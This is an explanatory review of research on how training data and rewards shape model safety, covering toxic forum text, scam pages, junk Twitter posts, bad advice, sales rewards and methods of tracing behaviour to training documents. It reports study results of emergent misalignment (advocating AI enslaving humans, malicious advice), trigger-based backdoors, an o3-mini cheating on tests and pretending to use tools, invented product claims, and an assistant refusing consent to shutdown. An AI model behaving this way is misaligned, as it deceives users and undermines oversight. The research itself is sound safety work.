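Developers continue to filter pretraining data for safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and they plan to add detectors for individual kinds of harm. A detector for fraud could have a drawback, because several studies suggest that a model with little exposure to harmful text may be worse at recognising or refusing it.

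*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of small models trained on data filtered by age, source, quality and toxicity. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), filtering out toxic text made those models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

Li and colleagues asked whether toxic text could also make toxicity easier to remove. Models represent concepts partly as directions in their internal activity. A small model has more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measured the overlap for concept i as

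Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of every other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept. In a tiny model with 12 artificial concepts and 4 dimensions, the average could not fall below √(8/44), or about 0.43. When a concept was rare in the training data, its overlap was high, and adding more examples of it brought the overlap down towards the level of the other concepts.

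Overlap between concepts matters because developers may try to suppress one of them. If a model was trained on so few scams that its direction for fraud largely overlaps with its direction for customer service, trying to suppress fraud would also make it worse at helping customers. Training on more examples of fraud might separate the two directions.

To test the idea on real text, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each model twice. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became better at detecting toxicity and, up to a share of 20%, also wrote more toxic text. The researchers then applied several methods of reducing toxicity. The table shows how toxic the resulting text was, from 0 to 100, for prompts from the ToxiGen test.

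| Method | Trained without 4chan | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example dialogues | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity while it writes. With every method, the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained without it. The difference was small with example dialogues and large with preference data and steering. Strong steering also made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

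The benefit was generally greatest at around 10–15% toxic text, and the researchers say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models trained on 4chan posts also had more training text in total, which may have contributed to the improvement. Without steering, prompts designed to produce harmful answers succeeded about equally often, at 80% for the model without 4chan text and 82% for the model with it. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5% respectively, a difference that could be chance in a test of 200 prompts.

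Toxicity is also easier to detect than fraud, because a 4chan insult is offensive in almost any setting, while "your refund expires in ten minutes" is fraudulent only if it is false. A model might learn a clear direction for pushy sales language from scam pages and still have no good way to tell a false deadline from a real one.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied how the selection of web text affects refusals. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then post-trained all the models on the same data, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Every model then refused nearly all harmful requests in the tests. Differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on harmless school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken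 refusals.

After the mathematics training, the model that had started with unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the one trained only on text with a score of 0. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained on no unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference is modest, and another pair of training runs might give a different result.

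Adding safer treatments of the same subjects had a larger effect. The researchers had a language model rewrite mildly and moderately unsafe pages to explain the risks, which lowered the rate to 33.6%. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and this lowered it to 25.1%. Educational articles about why the conduct was wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The full method, which also inserted a warning token into unsafe passages during pretraining, lowered it to 8.4%. The rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the token only during post-training. Korbak and colleagues had similarly found that markers for offensive text worked better when used from the start of pretraining than when introduced later.

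The refusal conversations included requests for help with fraud and deception, so they are relevant to whether an assistant would write a scam email when asked, but not to whether it would deceive a customer unprompted. Their success is unsurprising because they closely resemble the harmful requests in the tests. The safety score would probably miss many scams. It penalises hate, violence, sexual content, crime and risky advice, but a polite scam page offering to recover an airline fare might well score 0.

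Filtering sometimes helps. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most text about AI lowered the share of bad choices from 34.9% to 30.8% after post-training, though adding descriptions of good conduct worked much better. They also cite research in which thorough filtering left models without knowledge of dangerous technical subjects. That is useful when the aim is to remove knowledge, but an assistant needs knowledge of fraud.

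These results suggest removing scam pages from the training data and keeping or adding text that explains scams. If scam pages affect an assistant's conduct, removing them would reduce that effect, and the explanatory text would provide much of the same knowledge. A filter that removes both kinds of text because they use such similar vocabulary could leave an assistant less able to recognise a scam. Maini and colleagues tested a similar combination for unsafe text in general, but no experiment described here tested it for scams.

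### How near the studies come to the ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would vary only the amount of low-quality commercial text, give every model the same post-training, and count how often the assistant misleads users without being asked to.

| Study | Text that varied | Tested after the same post-training | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myntti and colleagues | Registers, including advertising | No | Knowledge and reasoning |
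| Graf and colleagues | Planted brand claims | Yes | Preference between two brands |
| Zhang and colleagues | Planted product claims, factual errors and triggers | Yes | Preferences, false beliefs and responses to triggers |
| Tice and colleagues | Descriptions of AI conduct | Yes | Choice between two stated actions |
| Li and colleagues | Offensive forum posts | Yes | Toxic language |
| Maini and colleagues | Unsafe web text, removed or rewritten | Yes | Compliance with harmful requests |

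None of the six experiments combines scam text with a test of unprompted deception. Myntti and colleagues used the most realistic commercial text, taken from actual websites, but studied only the base model. Graf and colleagues trained a model on commercial claims and continued through post-training, but measured only its preferences.

Tice and colleagues' study is the closest in design to an experiment on scam text. Their documents about good and bad conduct describe the same kinds of situation, so a difference between the two models must come mainly from how the AI behaves in the text. A scam experiment could likewise compare a model trained on fraudulent pages with one trained on warnings about the same frauds. Of the six studies, only Li and colleagues report training every version of their model twice, which a scam experiment would also need to do if the effect were small.

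The cost would be modest by the standards of the field. Tice and colleagues put the full cost of training one of their models at about $35,000. Adding text in a final stage of 1 billion tokens would cost much less, because all the models could start from the same base model.

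## Further training on junk posts and on bad financial advice

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers take a finished assistant and train it further. They may continue its pretraining, in which it predicts the next token of new raw text, or fine-tune it on dialogues, which teaches it to give particular answers to users. Fine-tuning on bad answers can change how an assistant behaves on unrelated subjects. The evidence that raw junk text does the same is weaker, and it comes from Twitter posts, which differ from scam pages in several ways.

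### Popular posts and clickbait

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained assistants on junk from a collection of a million public Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition, M1, was based on engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second, M2, was based on style. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high quality, and the high-quality posts were the control.

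Low-quality commercial text has more in common with M2 junk. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini listed clickbait, exaggerated claims, misleading information and "spam-like repetitive phrases or promotional content". They also listed conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the different kinds of post. When three people judged a sample by the same instructions, their verdicts matched 76% of GPT-4o-mini's labels.

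Each training set contained about 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining. The researchers trained four assistants, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on each set for three passes. This kind of training weakens an assistant's ability to follow instructions, so they fine-tuned the assistants on 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They gave the original Llama 3 8B the same fine-tuning before the comparison.

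The personality test was TRAIT, which describes situations and gives the model multiple-choice options for what it would do. Two of its eight traits are relevant to fraud: psychopathy, roughly a lack of empathy and remorse, and Machiavellianism, or manipulativeness. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Trait and model | Before training | M1 control | M1 junk | M2 control | M2 junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
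| Psychopathy, Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Psychopathy, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Psychopathy, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Psychopathy, Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Machiavellianism, Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Machiavellianism, Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Machiavellianism, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.7 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 28.7 |
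| Machiavellianism, Qwen3 4B | 48.0 | 18.0 | 26.1 | 15.9 | 18.6 |

Llama 3 8B accounts for most of the average effect of M1 junk on psychopathy scores. Across all four models, scores averaged 11.5 points higher after M1 junk than after M1 control text, but in the three Qwen models the average difference was only 3.3 points. M2 junk had almost no effect on psychopathy in the Qwen models. In three of the four models, Machiavellianism was slightly lower after M2 junk than after the high-quality posts.

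Even in Llama 3 8B, junk accounts for only part of the change. The model's psychopathy score also rose, from 2.2 to 39.7, after training on long posts that nobody had liked or answered, which the researchers chose as the opposite of junk. About half of the rise after training on junk therefore came from something both sets of posts share, or from the further training itself.

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures containing different shares of junk. With 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% M1 junk, the model's psychopathy scores were 39.7, 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7. With the same shares of M2 junk, they were 25.8, 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1. The lowest M2 score came from the mixture with 80% clickbait, which would be surprising if clickbait made the model more psychopathic. Swings this large suggest that a single score depends heavily on chance or on details of the training.

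A questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what a model would do. Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT because it tests decisions in concrete situations instead of self-descriptions such as "I am talkative". A damaged model might also pick answers at random. Random answering does not explain the result for Llama 3 8B, because its conscientiousness score stayed close to 90 in every M1 mixture, but it may explain the odd starting scores of Qwen3 4B, which were between 21 and 56 for all eight traits. Qwen3 4B normally reasons before it answers, and the test may not have suited it.

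### Compliance, reasoning and the role of length

Xing and colleagues also tested whether the models would follow harmful instructions, using a set of requests called AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers, and a higher score means more risk. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B, including two extra control groups.

| Further training text | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4 |
| M1 control | 68.0 |
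| M1 junk | 88.8 |
| M2 control | 83.8 |
| M2 junk | 84.4 |
| Random Twitter posts | 83.1 |
| C4, a cleaned collection of web pages | 75.2 |

The M2 junk and the high-quality posts made the model almost equally compliant, so the style of the posts seems to have mattered little. Even ordinary web pages raised the score by about 14 points. This fits earlier findings that further training on harmless material can weaken an assistant's refusals.

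M1 junk did have a larger effect than its control data, but much of that effect probably came from the posts being short. When only length varied, the risk score was 61.2 after training on long posts and 89.8 after short ones. When only popularity varied, it was 64.8 after ignored posts and 71.2 after popular ones. Some spam is short, such as a casino slogan, but affiliate reviews and pages of search-engine filler can run to a thousand words, so these results may not apply to them.

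Popular short posts were also angrier and more negative than the long posts nobody reacted to. Xing and colleagues suggest this could help explain the personality scores, but they have not shown that it does. If hostility was the cause, scam pages might have a weaker effect, because scammers like the fake agent at the Halden Air refund desk need to sound pleasant.

The clearest damage was to reasoning. On difficult school science questions that called for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% after training on M1 junk and 72.1% after training on the control text. Most errors came from skipping some or all of the reasoning. M2 junk lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 67.7%, but a mixture with 80% M2 junk scored 77.6%, so making a fifth of the text better quality was enough to prevent the loss. Low-quality commercial text makes up far less than 80% of any developer's training mix.

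The damage was hard to repair. After training the model on M1 junk, the researchers fine-tuned it on 50,000 ordinary instructions instead of 5,000. Its AdvBench score was still 17.4 points worse than the original model's, but that is far less post-training than a commercial assistant gets. The size of the damage depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. On a test of finding information in long texts, the gap between M1 junk and control was 18.7 points at the usual rate and 4.3 points at a tenth of that rate.

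The experiment also added the junk after the assistant's original post-training, whereas most web text comes before it. Tice and colleagues found that descriptions of bad AI conduct did more harm when they appeared late in training, so the Twitter results may overstate the effect of similar text in ordinary pretraining. The results are more relevant to a company that updates an assistant by training it on new web pages.

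### Bad answers that affect other subjects

Fine-tuning an assistant on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

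Betley, Warncke and colleagues later published the work in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, according to the account of the experiment in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

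When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves to cause the change. This supports the persona account, because an assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user is probably careless or malicious, while one that supplies it for a class is only being helpful. The result also fits the account's prediction that warnings about fraud do less harm in training data than fraudulent pages.

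Another result from the same paper fits the source-aware account. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and these models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. A model can therefore learn a bad character but show it only in the context in which the examples occurred.

### Risky financial advice

The dataset closest to fraud is a collection of risky financial advice from Turner and colleagues (2025), who also collected bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes an example of a financial question, in which a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. An assistant that recommends a gamble instead could cost this user money, as a scam would. But the assistant gains nothing from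 the loss and may not have said anything false, so the examples teach recklessness more than deceit.

Turner's team found strong effects in fairly small models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's models, with as few as 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. Coherence matters because a model that writes nonsense will sometimes appear malicious by accident.

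The effect largely disappeared when half of the training data was ordinary chat. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025, *Activation Oracles*) needed misaligned models to test a method for reading a model's internal activity, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on such mixtures, using each of Turner's three kinds of bad advice. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice became broadly misaligned. The other five mostly behaved normally on questions outside the subject of their bad advice.

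Gemma-2-9B did not react to the financial advice in the same way, so the one exception out of six may not mean that financial advice is unusually harmful. If the source-aware account is right, the models learned from the ordinary chat that the bad advice was limited to one subject. Pretraining provides the same contrast on a much larger scale, since a model trained on a page about a fake investment fund is also trained on an enormous number of honest pages on other subjects.

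Later training can also reduce emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on data such as risky financial advice and then applied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across several attempts. In one method, the model drafts an answer, improves it and trains on the improved version. This method reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of the runs. Training the models on their own answers, without selecting the better ones, produced much of the reduction.

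Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, usually became worse under the same methods. Africa and Mani suggest that the methods tend to remove misbehaviour that varies between attempts and strengthen misbehaviour that is consistent. If scam text led an assistant to flatter customers consistently, some kinds of later training might therefore reinforce the flattery. This is speculative, because their sycophancy test used wrong answers to arithmetic problems rather than sales talk.

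### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice on eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the different sets and asked each copy 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment, which they defined as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

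All eight kinds of bad advice produced similar levels of broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, which could matter for scam text because a successful scam has to be plausible.

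The researchers then mixed good and bad answers on the same subject, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when three-quarters of the answers were insecure. Both proportions are much higher than the share of scam pages in pretraining data. Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as minimums, because other research has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of planted data.

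The models trained by Karvonen and colleagues mostly stayed well behaved although half of their examples were bad, which may seem to conflict with the proportions from Wang and colleagues. The two teams used different models, advice and good examples. Wang and colleagues mixed bad health advice with good health advice, which teaches a model nothing directly about how to behave on other subjects. Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat as their good examples, which probably protects better because it covers many subjects and shows good behaviour on all of them.

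### The toxic persona

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on the activity of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, which produced 2.1 million features. They then compared each feature's activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most.

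A feature can increase without causing misbehaviour, so the researchers added each of the 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave, and then subtracted the strongest ones from the fine-tuned models. One feature stood out in both tests. They called it the toxic persona because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Their explanation, like the persona account, is that fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens a bad character that the model learned in pretraining, which also brings out that character's other traits. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found something similar for honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They identified a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in a well-behaved model, and restored an emergently misaligned model's honesty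 by shifting its activations along that direction.

The toxic persona feature shows that a character learned from pretraining text can later cause bad behaviour, but there is no sign that the model learned this one from scam pages. The passages that activated the feature most included a report on sexist remarks and jokes by fighter pilots about firing at mansions. Most of the nine other features with strong effects concerned sarcasm, fiction or hostile reviews, and none of the nine descriptions mentions advertising or fraud. Quotations and fiction may well be enough to teach a model this character.

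Scam pages may also be missing from the feature's typical passages because of where the researchers looked. They searched WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, which probably contains little spam. In a separate collection of chatbot conversations, one passage that activated the feature contained an instruction for the assistant to play a career counsellor who pursues money through deception and manipulation. The feature therefore responds to at least one character with a fraudster's methods.

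Measuring this feature could make an experiment on scam text more sensitive. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. A researcher could add small amounts of scam text and look for the same rise before any change in behaviour was large enough to detect.

### Text written by people

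Language models instructed to be wrong wrote nearly all the bad advice in these experiments. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on faulty material written by people, including insecure code from public projects, wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and broken or rule-breaking questions with their answers. The effect was much weaker, and the models produced many misaligned answers only when they had also become incoherent. After the researchers excluded models above a fixed level of incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset.

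Good human-written data had almost the same effect as bad data, and neither strongly activated the toxic persona. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, models trained on them were less incoherent and less misaligned. The unfamiliar style of the human text therefore seems to have caused at least some of the problem.

This weak result is only somewhat reassuring about scam text, which people also wrote until recently. A student who gets a calculation wrong is not trying to harm anyone, so the mistake is poor evidence of bad character, whereas someone running a fake refund desk is deliberately dishonest. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments do not rule out emergent misalignment from more clearly malicious human-written data.

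The format of the training text may matter even more than its author. The examples in all the fine-tuning experiments showed the assistant itself behaving badly, whereas a scam page shows someone else behaving badly and contains no user question or assistant reply. According to the persona account, training on a bad reply directly raises the odds that the Assistant is a bad character, while training on a scam page mostly makes the model better at imitating scammers. Researchers can reduce this difference by fine-tuning on web documents retrieved for their connection to a behaviour rather than on written dialogues.

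### Rewarding sales

Some assistants may learn to mislead customers because it works. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to sell electronic products. For each of 1,024 real product descriptions, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then fine-tuned the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

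They tested the models on 1,024 other products and had GPT-4o compare each pitch with the product description. The table shows the share of pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model | Before training | Trained on winning pitches | Also trained on customers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

In one example, about a case for a sports watch, the original model did not mention what the case was made of. After training on winning pitches, it praised the "high-quality materials". After the version of the training that included customers' reasons, it described the case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

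The absolute changes were small. If each model wrote one pitch per test product, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 for Qwen and from about 23 to 27 for Llama. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their summary is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%.

Increases in misrepresentation were also not consistently linked with sales success. Llama's trained versions won about 56% of contests against the original model, and in a separate test people preferred one trained version's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Qwen had the larger relative increase in misrepresentation, but its sales barely improved. In another task, the researchers trained the models to write popular social media posts about the news. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% for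 Qwen and fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53% for Llama.

Despite the small numbers, the mechanism is worth taking seriously because rewards can change what a model does even without any bad example to copy. Suppose a share s of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one with probability q. If the model writes two pitches independently, the share of winners with a false claim is

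s² + 2s(1 − s)q

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches are false, and the second covers pairs in which only one is. If customers are indifferent to the false claim, q is 0.5 and the share stays at s. If they prefer it slightly, so that q is 0.6, a share of 2% rises to 2.4%. If a model learned to match the winners exactly and the process were repeated, the share would reach about 11% after ten rounds. If customers were good at spotting false claims, q would be below 0.5 and the share would fall.

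Training a model to predict a scam page rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the scam worked. But when customers' choices determine the training data, the model practises selling in its own role as an assistant, and training reinforces whatever succeeds, including claims that no web page ever made. A reward for sales could therefore make an assistant deceptive even if its developer had removed every scam page from the training data.

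Wang and colleagues give further evidence that rewards alone can cause broad misalignment. They gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, a numerical reward for inaccurate answers in four subjects, including law and car maintenance. Some of the resulting models wrote in their private reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character. In another experiment, an o3-mini model learned to cheat on programming tests. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 standard questions, but it more often pretended to have used tools that it could not access. A general test for malice can therefore miss an increase in deception.

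El and Zou tested their sales models only on selling, so a false claim about silicone does not show that the model would mislead people in other situations. It also does not show that scam text contributed to the claim, because both models had already finished pretraining and El and Zou did not vary the pretraining data.

Scam text and sales rewards could still reinforce each other. In the formula, scam text in pretraining would affect the starting share s, and the reward would determine how fast that share grows. Suppose the scam text had raised s from 2% to 4%. With q at 0.6, ten rounds of selection would take that model to about 21%, compared with 11% for a model that started at 2%, so a gap of two percentage points would grow to about ten. An experimenter who compared the two models straight after post-training might find no clear difference, but then see one after giving both the same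 reward for sales.

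## Tracing behaviour back to training documents

The experiments so far start with a kind of text and look for its effect on a model. Data attribution works backwards from something a model did, such as inventing a refund deadline for a hotel guest, to estimate which training documents contributed to it. Researchers have used it to trace bad advice, toxic language and refusals, but apparently not unprompted fraud. The available methods measure different things, and documents that merely resemble the answer can easily skew the results of some methods.

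### Matching the words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

The tool first finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. Checking every document would take too long, so the researchers sorted all positions in the data alphabetically by the text that follows them, much like the index of a book. The tool then keeps the rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It ranks these documents by how closely their words match the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes less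 than five seconds.

Searching the training data for text that matches an assistant's answer works well for memorised strings. If an assistant without search gave 555-0142 as Halden Air's number, a match could show which training pages contained it. The method is much less useful for tracing a false deadline, because "expires in ten minutes" also appears on legitimate pages about login codes. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

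Small changes in wording also make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with some of the names replaced. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. Scam sites that reuse one template under many shop names would cause the same problem.

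For *TRACE*, Das, Jain and Chadha (2025) wrote 5,200 prompts that disguise harmful requests as fiction, teaching or research, such as a question about how a character in a crime novel would launder digital assets. When a model gave a harmful answer, they searched a collection of training documents for its wording. In one example, about money laundering, the matches came from investigative journalism and reports on financial crime.

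A scam page hides how the scam works. A fake refund desk, for example, tells callers to have their card ready but doesn't explain what happens to the card, whereas a reporter would. A model could therefore learn a great deal about fraud from people who oppose it, and would keep most of that knowledge even if its developer removed every scam page. The money-laundering example is only suggestive, because laundering money is different from cheating a customer, and a match with reports about it does not prove that the model learned from them. The search also covered only documents selected as unsafe, so the model may have had other sources.

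### Gradients and influence functions

A document can affect an answer without sharing any words with it. Researchers use gradients to detect this influence. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the loss changes when that parameter increases slightly. Training on a document moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that document.

Gradient similarity compares the gradient for the answer under investigation, gₐ, with the gradient for a training document, g_d:

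similarity = (gₐ · g_d) / (|gₐ| |g_d|)

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars stand for the length of each list. A value near 1 means training on the document would also make the answer more probable, 0 means it would make no difference, and a negative value means it would make the answer less probable. In a model with two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

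This describes one small training step from the model's current parameters and ignores the other documents, which may pull the parameters back. Influence functions take those documents into account. They estimate how a behaviour would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

dφ/dw = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, z)

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a false deadline, w is the extra weight given to document z, and θ\* is the trained parameters. ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the document, and ᵀ turns ∇φ into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how strongly the training data constrains the parameters. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

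A toy model shows how the formula works. Its only parameter, θ, is the number of urgent phrases it puts in a reply. It is trained on three pages containing 0, 0 and 3 urgent phrases, and the loss on a page with x phrases is ½(θ − x)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the average of the three counts, so θ\* = 1. The behaviour φ is θ itself, so ∇φ = 1. Each page adds 1 to the second derivative of the total loss, so H = 3. For the page with 3 urgent phrases, ∇ℓ = 1 − 3 = −2, so its influence is −1 × ⅓ × (−2) = ⅔.

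Removing the page means changing its weight by −1, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by ⅔, to ⅓. In fact it falls to 0, the average of the other two pages. The estimate is poor because the page is a third of the data. With 300 pages and the same average, the formula predicts a fall of 2/300 and the true fall is 2/299.

The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They traced one answer in which an assistant did not consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest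 model, the most influential texts included a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

The training texts behind a behaviour may look nothing like it on the surface. If an assistant invents a deadline for booking a hotel, that behaviour might come partly from novels about swindlers, which no spam filter would remove. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many texts. If this holds for deception, no single scam page is likely to matter much, even if scam pages as a group do.

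These results have important gaps. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the researchers calculated influence only for pretrained models, and they could search only part of the pretraining data. They also cite evidence that influence functions are poor at predicting the results of retraining a neural network. The estimates describe small changes around a finished model, so they could miss an effect of scam text early in training, when the model was still forming its basic concepts.

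### Internal activity and look-alike documents

A fourth method compares the model's internal activity as it reads each document with its activity as it produces the answer, then ranks the documents by similarity. Alternatively, a researcher can pick one internal feature, such as the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found, and rank documents by how strongly they activate it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, traced behaviour to training documents by combining a model's internal activity with the gradient of that activity. To test the method, they planted harmful examples in a set of ordinary instructions, fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and tried to find the planted examples. In every model, at least 98% of the 100 highest-ranked documents were planted, compared with between 6% and 23% for standard influence functions.

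The task was fairly easy because the harmful examples looked so different from the rest. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a similar test harder. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then ran a second version in which the harmless data included safe replies to harmful requests. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranked above every safe one.

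| Method | Ordinary safe data | With look-alike safe data |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

All three attribution methods often flagged refusals as unsafe examples, while the classifier, which uses only the text, was hardly affected. In a larger model, similarity of internal activity fell from 0.989 to 0.585. Scam pages resemble warnings about scams, just as unsafe examples resemble refusals, so an attribution method could easily trace a fraudulent answer to a consumer-protection page, and a developer who trusted the result would remove the wrong text.

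The methods ranked differently on other tasks, and none was best at every task. When Jiao and colleagues traced facts to their sources, several attribution methods did better than a keyword search, but only when the researchers had changed names in the documents to make shared wording less of a clue. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view of the data's influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim.

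### Checking the scores by retraining

The most direct way to check influence scores is to remove the high-scoring documents and retrain the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using bad career advice written for research on emergent misalignment. After training on nearly 6,000 bad answers, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave misaligned replies to about 45% of test questions. Removing a random fifth of the answers made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so the differences are more reliable than most in this field.

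When Paulo and colleagues instead removed the fifth of answers that WildGuard rated most harmful, the rate did not change significantly. The influence scores had therefore measured something real that the answers' apparent harmfulness did not fully capture. The most influential answers tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of their effect, and the researchers cannot convincingly explain the rest.

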